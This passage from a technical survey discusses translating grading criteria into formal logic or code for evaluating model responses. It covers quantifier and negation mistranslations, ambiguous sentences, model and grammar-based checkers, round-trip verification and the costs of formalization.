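The formula also passed refusals, because an answer that names nothing can't violate it. With a stricter prompt to answer from the evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma 4 31B's answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the increase came from refusals, and about three quarters of the passing answers were incorrect. A second rule requiring an actual answer would exclude refusals.

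### Errors in the translation

A formula can be valid code and still differ in meaning from the criterion. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists common mistakes models make, including choosing the wrong quantifier or scope, dropping or reversing a "not", and leaving out a condition. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) has separate categories for wrong scope and for a condition missing from an "if". The examples below use I for recommending ibuprofen and A for recommending aspirin.

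| Criterion | Correct formula | Mistranslation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every preprint | ∀x (P(x) → L(x)) | ∀x (P(x) ∧ L(x)) | Fails any report that cites a journal article |
| Labels at least one preprint | ∃x (P(x) ∧ L(x)) | ∃x (P(x) → L(x)) | Passes any report that cites a journal article |
| Does not recommend both ibuprofen and aspirin | ¬(I ∧ A) | ¬I ∧ A | Fails a response that recommends neither |
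| Labels every preprint except the authors' own | ∀x ((P(x) ∧ ¬Own(x)) → L(x)) | ∀x (P(x) → L(x)) | Fails a report for an exempt preprint |

If a criterion is mistranslated into a formula, the same error occurs every time the formula is used. This does more damage than a grader misreading "every", which may happen for one response and not the next, but it is also easier to find.

Sentences with two readings are especially hard to translate. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, June 2026) tested translation into a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about over time, whatever other agents do. One test sentence, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area," may mean that each rover can guarantee this alone or that the rovers can guarantee it together. A translation counted as correct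 only if it gave a formula for each reading.

The best systems correctly translated 85% to 88% of the 187 sentences that had one reading. On the 31 with two readings, GPT-5.4 scored 68% and the best of the small models trained for the task scored 63%. Two other trained models scored 33% and 27%. With only 31 sentences, each of these scores could be off by about 17 points, but every system did worse on them than on the sentences with one reading. Systems typically erred by giving only one reading or merging the two. A developer who receives a single formula from such a model may never learn that the criterion was ambiguous.

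Siddiqi (2026), in *FOLBench*, proposes a score for how well the quantifiers in a translation match those in a correct formula:

QSS = average over *q* of [ max over *q*′ of |scope(*q*) ∩ scope(*q*′)| ÷ |scope(*q*)| ]

Here *q* is a quantifier in the correct formula, *q*′ is one in the translation, and a scope is the set of formula parts that a quantifier governs. Siddiqi presents the score as good at catching reversed scope, but the formula as printed does this poorly. For example, suppose "every reviewer read a paper" means that each reviewer may have read a different one. In the correct formula, "every" governs Reviewer, Paper and Read, and "a" governs Paper and Read. In the reversed formula, "a" governs all three, so its scope contains both of the correct scopes and the score is a perfect 1. Including connectives and variables lowers the score only slightly.

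FOLBench also includes a test of logical equivalence, which would distinguish the two formulas. This test is more useful for grading because a formula that is 95% similar to the right one can still reverse a verdict. Siddiqi writes that the suite correlates strongly with expert judgments but gives no figure for the correlation. The experiments also excluded 33 of 2,836 sentence pairs in one dataset and 488 of 15,000 in another because the translating model had hallucinated formulas, so they provide little evidence about the worst translations.

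### Who checks the translation

If another model checks the formula, its errors matter too. Aruta and colleagues compared six models' judgments with those of experts on 598 translations, chosen to include many on which the models disagreed. Llama-3.3-70B matched the experts on 81.8%, GPT-5.4 on 56.9% and GPT-5.2 on 50.7%. The two GPT models often rejected a formula only because it used a different name from the reference, such as "patient_discharged" instead of "discharged". Aruta and colleagues conclude that the best translators were the worst judges. These naming differences were the main cause, and agreeing on names in advance might remove much of the problem.

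Missing a real translation error is more dangerous than flagging a correct translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* used Claude Opus 4.5 to check translations and reviewed 50 of its verdicts by hand. The model had flagged some formulas that were logically equivalent to the original, and it had missed a real error in six cases, such as one property substituted for another. For reversed conclusions, the paper used a fixed rule instead of the model.

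Another method is to translate the formula back into English. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) has a model do this for formalized mathematics with the code comments hidden, and adds a numerical check and a check for vacuous statements. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, then translate the English into logic again and have a program test whether the two formulas are equivalent. On Texas statutes, rules that failed this test drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed.

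Translating a criterion into logic, back into English and then into logic again detects unstable translations better than wrong ones. If a model reads "every reviewer read a paper" as being about one shared paper, it will translate its formula back into English as "there is a paper that every reviewer read", and translating that sentence into logic gives the same wrong formula.

Clark and Katz check a model's formula with a hand-built grammar of English and a solver, rather than a second model. The grammar derives the possible readings of a sentence, and the solver tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. The system abstains if it can't complete the search. When it did give a verdict, it was almost always right. Models repaired 4.8% of their wrong formulas without the system's feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when they saw the closest valid reading.

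When used for grading, this method accepts any reading that the grammar allows, including one the criterion's author didn't intend. It also uses logic without an equals sign, which cannot express that two things are different, so it can't represent "at least two" or "exactly five".

The translating model can also be biased by what it is about to grade. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) had a model extract the constraints from a problem before it saw the reasoning to be checked, because a model translating that reasoning might leave out the constraints it had broken. This raised success on robot-planning tasks from 88.4% to 94.7% but made little difference on family-relationship puzzles (70.7% without it, 69.3% with it). The equivalent precaution in grading is to finalize the formula before any model sees the response.

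Authors who can't read a formula can still test it on examples with known verdicts. For the preprint criterion, Report B tests for a formula that omits the ban on "peer-reviewed", Report C for one that applies the ban to journal articles, and Report D for one that passes a report when only a single work meets the requirement.

### Which criteria benefit, and what it costs

Translating a criterion into code or logic helps most with counts, and with "every", "no" and "only" when a program can reliably list the items, such as table rows or logged actions. It also helps with rules about order in a log, nested conditions and negated wording, since the program can apply the negation. It helps least with a short list of options joined by "or".

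Many criteria cannot be written as code. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, code could check 36% to 43% of the constraints in robot planning, 11% in competition mathematics and under 1% in the family puzzles. Han and Kim, who edited rubrics to make graders agree, could not convert any of 75 sub-criteria to code. Code can count words or search for the names of risks, but neither check tests whether a response "explains the risks clearly".

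Translating criteria also shifts work from grading to writing code or rules. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a coding agent wrote checking programs from the experts' rubrics and then looked for mismatches between the programs and the rubrics. Experts still inspected the logic item by item and rewrote subjective items as concrete properties that code could check. Elkoussy and Perez likewise expect that specialists will have to write the rules for real workflows, but have not studied how often those specialists would make mistakes.

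That effort is easier to justify for a rule that a company applies to every response than for a criterion written for one conversation, as many of HealthBench's are. A program that checks the preprint rule could grade thousands of reports, while one written for a single patient's question might run only a few times for each model tested.
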